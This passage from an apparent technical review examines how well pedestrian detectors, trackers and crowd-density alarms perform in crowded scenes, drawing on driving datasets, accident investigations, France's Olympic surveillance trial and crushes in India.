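The older version, FSDv1, links any two votes closer together than a limit its developers set for each class. Every connected group of votes becomes one object. Suppose the limit is 0.6 metres and two people stand 0.8 metres apart. Accurate votes form two groups, but a stray vote halfway between them is 0.4 metres from each, so it links the groups and the detector reports one person.

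FSDv2 divides space into cells, half a metre wide in the tests on Waymo's data, and makes a prediction from every cell that contains a vote. Because the votes for one object can fall into several cells, a small network passes information between neighbouring cells. Votes in the same cell are at most 0.71 metres apart on the ground, the length of the cell's diagonal, so accurate votes for the two people in the example always fall into different cells. A stray vote between the two people may add an extra candidate box, but it no longer joins them.

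Fan and colleagues measured the effect on the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of more than 200,000 frames from the automated driving company Waymo. They called an object crowded if its nearest neighbour of the same class was less than 2 metres away. FSDv1 merged about 6.9% of crowded pedestrians completely with other people, and merged some others partly. These are the scores at the harder of Waymo's two difficulty levels, which includes objects with very few lidar points:

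| | AP, uncrowded | AP, crowded | Recall, uncrowded | Recall, crowded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSDv1 | 75.1 | 71.9 | 80.2 | 75.9 |
| FSDv2 | 76.8 | 76.7 | 85.4 | 84.6 |

The comparison does not specify an object class, but its figures are probably for pedestrians, because FSDv2's overall AP of 77.4 equals its pedestrian score in the main results.

Crowding lowered AP by 3.2 points for the older detector and by almost nothing for the newer one, FSDv2. Dropping the linking step may not explain all of this improvement, because FSDv2 also combines features at several scales and normally trains for twice as long. AP rose by 4.8 points for crowded objects and by 1.7 points for uncrowded ones, so about 3 points of the gain in crowds are specific to crowding.

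The recall figures are less reliable. Overall recall should be a weighted average of the crowded and uncrowded figures, with the same weights for both detectors. FSDv1's overall recall of 78.2 implies that about 47% of objects are crowded. FSDv2's overall recall is 85.4, the same as its recall on uncrowded objects, which implies that hardly any are crowded. At least one of the numbers must be wrong or come from a different calculation.

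The 2-metre definition also covers two friends on an otherwise empty pavement. On a packed crossing, where people stand closer together than the diagonal of a cell, FSDv2 could still put two of them in one cell. The experiment is three years old and is weak evidence about current detectors, but it isolates one cause of merged pedestrians that is unrelated to NMS.

### A robot among students

A more recent test found little loss of accuracy in crowds. In *MobileOcc*, Kim, Dumont and colleagues (2025) used an existing person detector and tracker to prepare labels for recordings that a robot had made on a university campus in Texas. They then checked its output by hand in 300 frames, which included crowded, uncrowded and night scenes.

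In the crowded daytime frames, the detector found 480 people and reported five who weren't there. It missed six people who were visible and six who were hidden. Kim and colleagues give a recall of 98.8%, which leaves out the hidden people. With them included, it is

480 / (480 + 6 + 6) = 97.6%

In the uncrowded daytime frames, the detector missed one visible person, and recall was 99.5% when hidden people were excluded. The counts are too small to establish that crowding made a difference. Night had a clearer effect, with lower recall but still high precision.

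These results are much better than the CrowdHuman baseline's, but the scenes were probably much easier. If the three groups of frames were equal in size, a crowded frame contained about five people, compared with almost 23 in an average CrowdHuman image. The people who checked the boxes may also have missed some half-hidden people.

The robot has to find people in the image and also know where they are in space. Kim and colleagues trained two models to locate pedestrians in space using images from one forward-facing camera. The models' AP for pedestrians was 41.7% and 45.5%, averaged over four limits on position error, from 10 centimetres to 1 metre. A robot can therefore detect nearly everyone in view and still be uncertain whether it has room to pass between them.

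### Mixed traffic in India

Most well-known driving datasets come from cities with clear lanes and few kinds of vehicle. *IDD* (Varma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2018) introduced the India Driving Dataset, which has 10,004 labelled images from Bangalore, Hyderabad and their outskirts. The images show pedestrians crossing wherever they can and motorcycles carrying several riders. One shows a herd of buffalo on the road at dusk.

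Varma and colleagues tested whether models trained on Cityscapes or BDD100K work on these roads. Cityscapes, the source of the CityPersons images, consists mostly of German street scenes, and BDD100K comes from the United States. The models assigned a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. The score for each class is the IoU between the pixels a model assigned to it and the correct ones, as a percentage.

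| Trained on, and tested on Indian roads | Person | Motorcycle | Car | Truck | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 30 | 47 | 58 | 30 | 19 |
| BDD100K | 38 | 44 | 52 | 21 | 13 |
| India Driving Dataset | 73 | 80 | 89 | 79 | 78 |

Transfer worked much better in the opposite direction. A model trained on the Indian images scored 74 for people in Cityscapes, only seven points below a model trained on Cityscapes. Detectors trained on CrowdHuman also transferred well to sparser streets. But the Indian dataset has about twice as many labelled images as Cityscapes and a wider range of scenes, so its denser traffic may not be why the model trained on it transferred well.

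Per-pixel scores don't measure whether a model separates neighbouring objects. A model that marks five overlapping pedestrians as a single "person" region gets a perfect score, although an automated car would need to track each pedestrian.

*BMD-45* (Sharma, Mhatre and colleagues, 2026) tested box detectors on about 46,000 daytime images from 3,679 street cameras in Bengaluru. One detector, RT-DETRv2, had an AP of 33.6% after training on UA-DETRAC, a set of Chinese highway images, and 83.8% after training on the Bengaluru images. The comparison covers only cars, buses and vans, so the gap doesn't come from unfamiliar vehicles such as auto-rickshaws.

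The number of vehicles per image doesn't explain it either, since UA-DETRAC averages 8.6 boxes and the Bengaluru training set 10.5. A more likely reason is UA-DETRAC's limited variety. Its 1.2 million boxes show only about 8,200 different vehicles, which reappear in successive video frames from 24 locations.

Part of the gap may also come from the labels. Volunteers labelled the Bengaluru images by correcting boxes that a version of RT-DETRv2 had drawn, so another RT-DETRv2 trained on those labels has an advantage in reproducing them. The volunteers' combined labels also missed about one vehicle in six, judging by the error rates that Sharma and colleagues report against expert labels.

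A separate set of 3,000 images with expert labels avoids that problem. The best detector trained on the India Driving Dataset scored 46% on it, and the best one trained on TrafficCAM, a smaller set from Indian street cameras, scored 39%. Sharma and colleagues attribute TrafficCAM's lower score to its small size and few camera positions. One would otherwise expect it to be the better preparation, because street cameras look down from poles while the India Driving Dataset was filmed from cars. Grounding DINO scored 13% without any training on traffic images from India.

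*The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025) reports a smaller gap for detectors trained on COCO. On Bengaluru street cameras, they scored 40% for cars, buses and trucks, and 67% after local training. This isn't independent confirmation, because the images come from the same camera network and the same institute organised the labelling.

Sharma and colleagues came close to measuring how crowding affects detection. They gave each image a difficulty score that rises with the number of vehicles, how much they overlap, how small they are and how much several detectors disagree. They then made two mixtures of Bengaluru and UA-DETRAC images, one chosen at random and one favoring difficult images. RT-DETRv2 trained on the Bengaluru images scored 63% on the random mixture and 64% on the difficult one. Either the difficulty score doesn't capture what makes detectors fail, or the two mixtures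 were too similar for a difference to appear. A table of recall by number of vehicles would have been more informative.

### Lidar in dense traffic

Dokania, Abdul Hafez and colleagues (2022) recorded the streets of Hyderabad with lidar and six cameras for *IDD-3D*. The frames average about 14 labelled objects, and some have 50 to 60 or more. Vehicles drive so close together that the nearest ones block the lidar's view of those behind.

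Pedestrians were hard to detect even within 30 metres. The best of the tested detectors had an AP of 28.6% for pedestrians, while the best results were 70% for cars and 66% for people on scooters. Pedestrians scored lower than cars even though their matching rule was looser, requiring an IoU of 0.3 rather than 0.5.

Accuracy also fell steeply with distance. For the CenterPoint detector, AP for vehicles was 89% within 10 metres, 68% between 10 and 25 metres, and 26% beyond 25 metres. Some of this decline would happen even on an empty road, because the number of lidar points on an object falls roughly with the square of its distance. A car 25 metres away gets about a twenty-fifth of the points it would get at 5 metres. Dokania and colleagues don't score hidden and fully visible vehicles separately, so the share of the decline caused by blocked views is unknown.

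Training on foreign lidar data first brought mixed results:

| Detector | First trained on | Average AP | AP for pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | Indian data only | 50.0 | 28.6 |
| CenterPoint | nuScenes (Boston and Singapore) | 52.0 | 22.5 |
| SECOND | Indian data only | 44.3 | 19.5 |
| SECOND | KITTI (Germany) | 44.9 | 23.7 |

The average score over all classes rose slightly for both detectors, but the pedestrian score fell by six points for one and rose by four for the other. All four detectors were also trained on the Indian data, so the table doesn't show how a detector trained only on foreign data would perform in India.

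### Cattle and other animals

Cityscapes has no class for animals. A detector that has learned only its classes can't identify a buffalo, and may label it something else or treat it as background. Lidar may still detect an obstacle of that size, but without a class the car has little basis for predicting how the animal will move.

Kumar, Reddy and Rajalakshmi (2025), in *DriveIndia*, labelled almost 67,000 images from cars in southern India and included a single class for all animals. These are some of the results for detectors trained on the same dataset:

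| Class | Labelled objects | AP at an IoU of 0.5 | AP averaged over stricter IoUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 135 | 76.9 | 47.1 |
| Pedestrian | 11,806 | 75.4 | 50.1 |
| Motorcycle | 9,795 | 94.7 | 70.3 |
| Car | 11,959 | 94.5 | 81.9 |

The detectors score about as high on animals as on pedestrians, although Kumar and colleagues report that they often miss animals or confuse them with other classes. The score for animals is uncertain because all 135 appear in just 62 images, several of which may be successive frames of the same cattle. Kumar and colleagues checked that the training and validation images had similar proportions of each class, but this wouldn't prevent neighbouring frames from ending up in both sets.

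Each of the 62 images contains only about two animals, so the result provides little evidence about herds. Night scenes are also rare in the dataset, and a dark buffalo on an unlit road is likely to be much harder to detect than a cow at noon. The traffic is less dense than the dataset's purpose suggests, with an average of seven labelled objects per image, the same as in COCO.

Motorcycles may be a more common source of crowding errors than cattle. Kumar and colleagues label riders separately from their vehicles. When two people ride one motorcycle, their "person" boxes overlap almost completely when seen from a car behind, and NMS may delete one. The high score for motorcycles doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't depend on detecting the riders.

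### When a full scene slows the car's response

To compare every pair among n candidate boxes, NMS would need n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or 19,900 for 200 boxes and 1,999,000 for 2,000.

In practice NMS usually needs far fewer comparisons, because it compares each candidate only with the boxes it has already kept. With 2,000 candidates and 50 objects, that is at most 100,000. Even two million comparisons wouldn't necessarily cause a noticeable delay. At roughly 20 arithmetic operations each, they add up to 40 million operations, while a typical backbone needs tens of billions for every image. A delay is more likely on a slow processor that makes the comparisons one after another.

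Developers can also limit computation. If only the 1,000 highest-scoring candidates reach NMS, it has at most 499,500 pairs to compare. Detectors with a fixed number of query slots do the same amount of work on an empty street as on a full one. Either limit can prevent delays in crowded scenes, but it can also make the detector miss objects.

Sequential detectors have no such protection unless someone limits their output. Rex-Omni needed 16 seconds to produce about 410 boxes, and a car at 50 km/h travels over 220 metres in that time. Current sequential detectors are therefore too slow to decide when to brake in a crowd.

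The amount of computation a lidar detector needs can depend more on the size of the scene than on the number of people in it. Some designs calculate features for every cell of a grid on the ground, including the empty ones. Their computation doesn't increase when a street fills with pedestrians, but extending the range from 75 metres to 200 gives about seven times as many cells. Fully sparse detectors such as FSDv2 skip most of the empty space. Fan and colleagues warn that designs that search for the neighbours of individual points become too slow in scenes with more than 100,000 points.

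The steps after detection can also take longer in a crowd. A tracker has to match each new box to a person from the previous frame, and with 100 people there are 10,000 possible pairs. The work grows similarly for a model that predicts how people will react to one another.

At 50 km/h, a car travels 0.7 metres in 50 milliseconds. Suppose it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, and would have stopped just short of a pedestrian. If it starts braking 50 milliseconds later, its speed when it reaches the pedestrian is

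√(2 × 7 × 0.7) ≈ 3.1 metres per second

or about 11 km/h. An attacker could also cause such delays deliberately, by making a detector produce a flood of false candidate boxes.

### From a missed box to late braking

A detector's output goes through several more steps before it reaches the brakes. *From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review of camera systems for protecting pedestrians and cyclists, describes a common sequence in which a tracker connects each person's positions over time and another model then predicts their path. Some systems also estimate what the person intends to do.

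Trackers often wait for several detections before they accept a new object, so that the car doesn't brake for every brief false positive. Suppose a tracker requires three detections in a row and the detector finds a person in each frame with probability p. The average wait is

(1/p³ − 1) / (1 − p) frames

If misses are independent from frame to frame, a detector that finds a person 95% of the time needs 3.3 frames on average to detect them three times in a row. The CrowdHuman baseline found 65% of heavily overlapping people, and at that rate the average is 7.5 frames. At ten frames per second, the difference is 0.42 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 6 metres. Occasional misses in a crowd can therefore cause much more delay than slow processing.

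The formula assumes that each frame offers a new chance of detection, which is often untrue in a crowd. If two people stay in line with the camera, their boxes overlap in every frame, and NMS can delete the same person's box each time. Repeated frames help most when the car or the people move enough to change the overlap.

Once a tracker has accepted a pedestrian, it can use their earlier speed to estimate their path if the detector loses them for half a second. At 1.4 metres per second the pedestrian moves 0.7 metres in that time, so the estimate remains useful unless they suddenly stop or turn. The tracker can't make this estimate for someone who was never detected, because it has no earlier path to extend.

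Kim and colleagues' results suggest how much predicting pedestrians' movement depends on detecting them accurately. For pedestrians that one of their models located to within 1 metre, its velocity estimates had an average error of 0.36 metres per second. Over all labelled pedestrians, the average error was 1.00 metre per second. An error of 1 metre per second puts the predicted position 2 metres off after two seconds, enough to place a pedestrian standing on the kerb in the lane. The models also sometimes confused walking forwards with walking backwards.

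When a detector merges two people into one box, it distorts predictions of their movement. Suppose one box covers two people at the kerb, and one steps into the road at 1.4 metres per second while the other stays put. The box stretches, and its centre moves at only 0.7 metres per second. A model that follows the centre will predict that the person walking reaches the car's lane later than they do.

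### What lidar and radar can recover

Several sensors together can find more people than one, as long as they miss different people. If a camera misses 10% of pedestrians and lidar misses 20%, and their misses are independent, together they miss only 2%. But if a van hides 8% of the pedestrians from a car carrying both sensors, the combined system misses at least 8%.

Lidar is most useful for people whose boxes overlap in the camera image but who stand at different distances. It also works at night, when Kim and colleagues' camera-based detector missed more people. But the system can recover someone the camera missed only if it lets lidar propose objects by itself.

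Kim and colleagues' labelling method uses lidar to locate detected people more accurately, but not to find people the camera-based detector missed. For each person detected in the camera image, it estimates a three-dimensional body and then adjusts it to fit the lidar points. On recordings with several people at a distance, this reduced the average position error of the body's joints from 106 to 84 millimetres. The same system does run a separate lidar detector when building its map of fixed objects, because pedestrians outside the camera's view would otherwise become part of the map.

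Radar measures distance and speed towards or away from the car, and works in darkness and fog. It is worse at separating people who are side by side. A radar that can distinguish directions 2 degrees apart can separate objects about 0.7 metres apart at 20 metres. Two people walking shoulder to shoulder at the same speed may therefore produce a single signal, which shows that someone is ahead but not how many people there are.

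Adding a sensor at a different viewpoint helps detect people behind a parked vehicle more than adding another to the car's roof. Zhang and colleagues point out that cameras on poles and buildings complement those on cars because they cover a wider area. A roadside camera could detect a child between two parked vans and warn approaching cars, if the message arrives in time.

### Accident investigations

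Accident reports seldom let readers clearly separate a detector's errors from those of later steps. One of the most detailed reports concerns a single pedestrian rather than a crowd. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact.

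The software then changed its classification of her several times, between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It detected an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed braking for another second because its developers had designed it to avoid reacting to false alarms. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone.

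This system detected the woman for more than five seconds, so a test that counted only missed objects might have given it a good score. The failure came from unstable class labels and how the tracker used them. The same could happen in mixed traffic, where a person beside a motorcycle or a cart can resemble several classes from one frame to the next.

In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child on a crowded street near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. The child had minor injuries. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation and said that the child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, and that other children, a crossing guard and more double-parked vehicles were nearby.

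Waymo says the car detected the child as soon as they began to emerge from behind the SUV, and braked from about 27 km/h to less than 10 km/h before the impact. If that is correct, the child was hidden until then and the detector didn't miss a visible person. But Waymo is under investigation, and checking its account would require the sensor recordings to establish when any part of the child first came into view and when the detector's first box appeared.

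NHTSA asked whether the car had been cautious enough for a school street with young pedestrians nearby. Better detection can't replace that caution, because no detector on the car can detect a child who is completely hidden. The car can only keep its speed low enough to stop if one appears. If a child could appear 5 metres ahead, and the car needs 0.3 seconds to react before braking at 7 metres per second squared, it can stop in time only at speeds up to about 23 km/h.

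## Camera monitoring of mass gatherings

Police and event organisers use cameras to estimate how tightly people are standing and to get a warning while there is still time to relieve the pressure. In a crush, people usually die because the pressure of other bodies stops them breathing. A crowd alarm therefore depends on how many people share a small area, whereas a car has to detect each person in its path. "Density" here means people per square metre of ground, not people per image.

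### From a count to an alarm

A typical system works in five steps:

1. Software counts the people in a zone that an installer has marked in the camera image.
2. It divides the count by the ground area of the zone.
3. If the result exceeds a set threshold, it alerts an operator.
4. The operator checks the picture and decides whether the danger is real.
5. Staff on the ground close an entrance, open an exit or redirect people.

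Suppose an alarm is set to sound at 4 people per square metre, and 120 people stand in a zone of 20 square metres. The true density is 120 / 20 = 6, so the alarm should sound. But if the detector finds only 65% of the people and makes no false detections, it counts 78, which gives a density of 78 / 20 = 3.9, and the alarm doesn't sound. The 65% is invented for this example, but Chu and colleagues' baseline detected the same share of heavily overlapping people on CrowdHuman.

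With a constant recall of 65%, the alarm would sound only at a true density of 4 / 0.65, or about 6.2. The installer could correct for this by lowering the threshold to 2.6. In practice recall tends to fall as people move closer together, and then no single correction works. Here is the same zone with invented recall figures:

| True density | Recall | Reported density |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 1.90 |
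| 4 | 80% | 3.20 |
| 6 | 65% | 3.90 |
| 7 | 55% | 3.85 |
| 8 | 45% | 3.60 |

The reported density never reaches 4, and it falls as the crowd becomes more dangerous. An operator who saw it drop from 3.9 to 3.6 might conclude that people were leaving. False detections can offset misses in a total count, as they did in the animal surveys, but a false detection at the quiet end of a platform does not correct an undercount at the foot of the stairs.

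The size of the zone also affects the measured density. In a zone of 100 square metres, 120 people might crowd into 20 square metres by a gate while another 120 spread over the remaining 80. Even a perfect count would give an average of 2.4 people per square metre, although the density at the gate is 6. Smaller zones would reveal the danger, but missing a few people would change the reading more.

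Late alarms leave little time to respond. If one more person per second enters a 50-square-metre space than leaves it, the density rises from 4 to 6 people per square metre in 100 seconds. An operator has to check the alert and reach a steward within those 100 seconds, but an alarm that sounds only at 6.2 people per square metre comes after they have passed.

### Counting boxes, heads or density

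The simplest way to count a crowd is to count a detector's boxes, but non-maximum suppression (NMS) deletes some of them when people overlap. Head boxes are smaller and overlap less than full-body boxes, and a head is often visible from a raised camera when the body below it is hidden. However, a distant head may cover only a few pixels.

Density maps avoid separating people altogether. Khan, Menouar and Hamila (2023), in *Visual Crowd Analysis*, describe them as the standard method for counting people in images. The training map adds up one blob per labelled head, as in Delplanque and colleagues' livestock counts:

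D(x) = Σᵢ G(x − xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the position of head i, and G is a blob whose values sum to one. A network learns to produce this map from the image, usually by minimising the squared difference at each pixel. Summing the map inside a zone gives that zone's count.

A density-map network can learn that a certain texture of hair and shoulders usually means about three people per patch, without locating each one. It has no boxes for non-maximum suppression to delete and no query slots to run out of. But an operator can't check which people the software counted, and the map doesn't give the individual positions needed to track people from frame to frame.

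Researchers usually score these models by mean absolute error (MAE), the average difference between the estimated and true count per image, regardless of direction. On one part of the ShanghaiTech dataset, a standard test for crowd counting, the MAE fell from 110.2 people for a 2016 model to 66.1 for a 2022 model.

Khan and colleagues object that this average can hide large errors on very dense or blurred images. Imagine a test with 90 images of 100 people and ten images of 2,000. A model that is off by five people in each of the first group and misses 600 in each of the second has an MAE of

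(90 × 5 + 10 × 600) / 100 = 64.5

That looks slightly better than the 2022 result, but the model undercounts every dense crowd by 30%. MAE also gives equal weight to overcounts and undercounts of 600, although only an undercount can prevent an alarm. A more useful measure for crowd safety would be the share of zones above the threshold that the model counts as below it.

Khan and colleagues add that results from older datasets will not carry over to extreme density, bad weather or poor light. They also say that models small enough to run on cheap hardware near the camera are less accurate in very dense crowds. Cities with thousands of cameras have good reason to want such models.

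### France's trial around the 2024 Olympics

France tested crowd alarms under a law of May 2023, which allowed software to analyse security camera images in real time at sports, leisure and cultural events until 31 March 2025. The software could look for eight kinds of incident, including excessive density, sudden crowd movement, intrusion and abandoned objects. The law forbade the software to use face recognition or other biometric data, according to Clubic's *Drones, vidéos, reconnaissance faciale*.

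The official evaluation report, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), covers four users. The Paris police, the national railway SNCF and the Paris transport operator RATP used software from the company Wintics, and the city of Cannes used a product from Videtics. These are the alerts for density and crowd movement:

| User and event | Density alerts | False density alerts | Crowd movement alerts |
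|---|---|---|---|
| Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 42 | 2 |
| RATP, Olympics | 346 | 41 | 0 |
| SNCF, Olympics | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Cannes, film festival | 0 | not applicable | 0 |

Only 10% of the police's density alerts and 12% of RATP's were false, compared with 78% of RATP's alerts for abandoned objects. The committee judged the software's density detection satisfactory overall.

These figures measure precision, and the users rarely measured recall. To find missed events, somebody has to watch the same footage and note every dangerous density. The committee asked users several times to check samples this way, but only some did, and only occasionally. SNCF reviewed the overcrowding at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024 and found that none of the cameras it had set up for density alerts could have captured it. SNCF's perfect precision is also based on only five alerts. A system whose alerts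 were right only 55% of the time would get five out of five about one time in twenty.

Users often set high thresholds to spare their operators false alarms, which also kept the number of alerts low. The Comité d'évaluation gives the example of a threshold of more than ten people standing at more than 5 per square metre, and attributes the lack of density alerts at the Cannes festival to such settings. If the software also missed 35% of the people, a threshold of 5 would correspond to a true density of 7.7. Users can't tell from a lack of alerts alone whether an event was safe or the threshold was too high.

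Several causes of error involved the cameras. In the police's tests, the software had trouble counting tightly packed people because the cameras were so high. Cameras too close to the public also worked less well, since they didn't show whole bodies. Technicians had adjusted the settings in fine weather, and heavy rain at the start of the Olympics forced users to switch some cameras off. The software worked less well at night. Some cameras sent their images over 4G, which could deliver too few frames per second for the analysis. Results were better in enclosed places such as metro corridors.

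Crowd movement is harder to assess. The committee first includes it among the incidents that the software detected satisfactorily, then calls the results uncertain and in need of improvement. The second judgement fits the evidence better. RATP had set the speed threshold for alerts so high that it recorded only one alert during the trial, at a Taylor Swift concert before the Games. SNCF mentions only two detections, too few to draw a conclusion. The software could also mistake a group walking calmly in one direction for a surge. A speed threshold can't easily distinguish a fleeing crowd from passengers hurrying to a train.

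None of the density alerts led to an intervention on site. RATP considered only one of its 305 correct alerts operationally relevant. The committee points out that dense crowds form where staff are already present, such as at exits and ticket machines, and that these staff would probably have reacted without an alert. The Olympics had unusually many police officers, so the trial provides little evidence about events with few staff, where alerts would be most useful. SNCF didn't use the software at stations near the main stadium because so many officers were there.

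The law committee of the French Sénat concluded in 2025 that the results were too limited to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it. Parliament has since extended the trial twice. The first extension, to the end of 2027, came with the legislation for the 2030 Winter Olympics (article 35, according to the Sénat's record of the negotiations). The second, in a law of 18 August 2026 known as RIPOST, runs to the end of 2030 and opens the trial to some public buildings. *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), by La Quadrature du Net, a group that campaigns against such surveillance, reports that the Constitutional Council upheld almost the entire law. According to Clubic, the Council limited each authorisation for permanently threatened sites to three months, renewable.

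During the debate in May 2026, Senator Marie-Pierre de la Gontrie argued that the software did not work for crowd movement. The interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, called it an indispensable aid for operators facing many screens, according to Public Sénat's *Loi « RIPOST »*. The trial supports neither statement very well. It produced very few crowd movement alerts and included hardly any checks for missed events, so it can't show that the software fails. No one intervened over density, which doesn't suggest that the software was indispensable there.

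### Crushes in Kolkata, Prayagraj and Puri

On 17 October 2026, a crush in Kolkata at a pandal, a temporary structure for the Hindu festival Durga Puja, killed 19 people and injured 25. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, linked the disaster to weaknesses in crowd cameras. It reported that Kolkata's police send thousands of camera feeds to a command centre, where software raises an alert if local crowd density crosses a threshold.

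Mint reports that people's outlines begin to blur together at 4 to 5 people per square metre, which is also the density at which alarms become important. It says umbrellas, rain ponchos and reflections from wet ground reduce the accuracy of head detection by more than 65%. The article attributes this figure only to "a research", so readers can't check which detector and images were used or how accuracy was defined.

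It is unclear whether the 65% loss is in percentage points or relative to the detector's dry-weather performance. If a detector finds 90% of heads in dry weather, it would find 25% in rain under the first reading and about 32% under the second. At 6 people per square metre, the software would report 1.5 or 1.9. Either error would keep almost any alarm from going off, but rain might affect Kolkata's software much less or much more than the system in the unnamed study.

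Mint also doesn't report whether the software was analysing the cameras at the pandal that evening, or what crowd density it estimated there. Sharma reports in *Rain, narrow exits, false alert* that the police's preliminary findings cite inadequate crowd control, too few security staff, narrow gates and a sudden downpour. Police are also investigating a loudspeaker announcement that the structure was about to collapse. NDTV Profit's *Announcement Before Deadly Kolkata Stampede Caught On Video* describes people inside hesitating to go out into the rain while others kept trying to enter.

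These accounts include no software estimate to compare with the actual crowd, so a detector's role in the disaster is only suspected. An accurate alarm might have helped if the crowd was already dangerously dense before the announcement, but if people were standing safely until they heard it, the alarm would have come too late to prevent the rush.

Camera footage could help settle the question. Police planned to use it to establish how the crowd became unmanageable, according to ETV Bharat's *Kolkata Police Hands Chorbagan Stampede Case To Detective Department, 7 Arrested* (2026). Six days later they said footage from 16 of the roughly 32 cameras in and around the pandal was unavailable, as ETV Bharat's *Kolkata Stampede* (2026) reports. Those cameras may still have been on during the crush, because a live feed can work while the recorder fails. A special investigation team under a retired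 judge had three months to report. It would need the alert log and the thresholds as well as the footage to assess the software.

A crush at the Maha Kumbh, a Hindu festival in Prayagraj, killed at least 30 people before dawn on 29 January 2025. The authorities had installed cameras with crowd-analysis software. Two days later, officials were searching footage for evidence of crushes elsewhere on the site, according to Hindustan Times' *Panel members begin probe into Kumbh stampede*. The newspaper had reported at least seven deaths in another incident about 3 kilometres away. The search suggests that live alerts had not given officials complete information, although the officials may only have been checking what they already knew.

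A judicial commission began examining the footage, the site and the events that led to the overcrowding. The newspaper's account of the commission's first day doesn't include any density readings or alerts. It describes limited access to exits and people breaking through barricades, both of which could cause a crush even if every camera counted correctly.

An inquiry in the city of Puri examined the surveillance software after three people died there in June 2025, when two trucks drove into a crowd of about 1,500 during the Rath Yatra chariot festival. Hindustan Times' *Top cops were absent, AI surveillance failed* cites excerpts from the unpublished inquiry report. Senior officers were absent from the scene, only 123 of the 275 cameras planned for the city's command centre ever worked, and the density analysis was missing. No detector was running, so better recall would not have changed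 the outcome.

### Accuracy claims for Bengaluru's stadium

Eleven people died in 2025 in a crush outside the M. Chinnaswamy cricket stadium in Bengaluru. For the 2026 season, the stadium's home team hired Staqu to connect its crowd software, Jarvis, to more than 500 existing cameras. According to Business Today, Staqu claims 99% detection accuracy "in similar high-stakes environments", namely a G20 summit and a temple inauguration in Ayodhya.

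The 99% claim does not come from the stadium, and the article doesn't explain what the figure measures. Jarvis counts people, recognises actions such as running or falling, reads number plates and compares faces with a list. A figure for one of these tasks does not measure performance on the others.

Suppose a claim of 99% accuracy means that the software correctly judges whether there is danger in 99% of cases. Over a four-hour match, 500 cameras produce 120,000 camera-minutes. If 20 of those camera-minutes show a dangerous crowd, software that never raises an alarm is right 99.98% of the time. Software that raises a false alarm in 1% of camera-minutes produces 1,200 false alarms, or five every minute, and operators would soon stop checking them carefully. A useful claim would give the share of dangerous situations the software detected and the number of false alarms per hour.

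If the figure instead refers to finding people, it is far higher than published test results. Chu and colleagues' baseline missed 19% of the people in CrowdHuman. In *IndoorCrowd*, a 2026 test in university buildings, the best detector found 83% of the people, and 90% of its boxes were correct. Scores could be higher on easier images, but a packed stadium is unlikely to be easier than a university hall with about eight people in view.

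Staqu's founder says the system flags a potential emergency when crowd density rises unexpectedly while people are running. Requiring both signs could prevent a marathon or a celebration from setting off an alarm. But people can't run when they are packed tightly together, and a fatal crush can build up slowly in a crowd that is barely moving. Business Today also quotes him as saying the system sends alerts before density reaches critical levels, so it may have a separate rule for slow crushes. The article describes monitoring that begins when spectators enter the gates, but the deaths in 2025 happened outside them.

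### Broken tracks and swapped identities

Counting shows how many people are in a zone, but operators also want to know where those people are going. To follow them, operators use trackers like those in automated cars. The trackers give each person a number and match new detection boxes to predicted positions.

Suppose two people, A and B, walk towards each other. As A passes in front of B, the detector reports only one box. The tracker assigns it to A and temporarily keeps B's number. If B reappears quickly near the predicted position, B gets the same number back. If B stays hidden too long, the tracker drops the number and assigns a new one when B reappears, which splits B's track in two. If the detector reports two boxes again and each is closer to the position predicted for the other person, A and B swap numbers. The software may then record both people as having turned round.

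MOTChallenge is the main series of tests for this task, and its crowded sequences, called MOT20, contain up to 246 people per frame. A detector that missed 19% of them, as on CrowdHuman, would leave 47 people without a box in such a frame. The usual score subtracts every kind of error from 100%:

MOTA = 1 − (missed objects + false positives + identity switches) / labelled boxes

*IndoorCrowd* (Nae, Moldoveanu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same format for video from fixed cameras in four places on a university campus. These results are for the RT-DETR-L detector with the BoT-SORT tracker. A person is "mostly lost" if the tracker follows them for less than a fifth of their time in view.

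| Place | People per frame | MOTA | Mostly lost | Identity switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large atrium with seating | 12.2 | 40.2% | 38.9% | 53 |
| Corridor | 5.4 | 79.4% | 13.1% | 52 |
| Entrance hall | 8.0 | 81.4% | 9.1% | 36 |
| Atrium with columns | 6.9 | 23.2% | 9.1% | 20 |

In the most crowded location, the tracker lost more than a third of the people for most of their time in view. Nae and colleagues blame density, small size and occlusion. Small size probably matters a great deal, because the average box is only 61 pixels across, compared with 136 in the corridor. Overlap between people is more common in the corridor, where the tracker does much better. The most crowded location has 12 people per frame, which is far from a mass gathering, though the researchers call any frame with more than ten people dense.

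The lowest score comes from the atrium with columns, which is only moderately full. Identity switches explain little of this, although the researchers blame frequent switches caused by the overhead view and the columns. The labelled tracks there contain about 2,570 boxes, so the 20 switches lower MOTA by only 0.8 percentage points. Few people went untracked for most of their time in view, so most of the remaining errors are probably false positives, or boxes on people whom the annotators did not label.

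A low number of identity switches can also mislead, because a person whom the detector never finds can't swap identities with anyone. In the most crowded place, the smaller detector YOLOv8n produced 49 switches with the same tracker, fewer than RT-DETR-L's 53, but it missed 51.5% of the people for most of the time they were in view.

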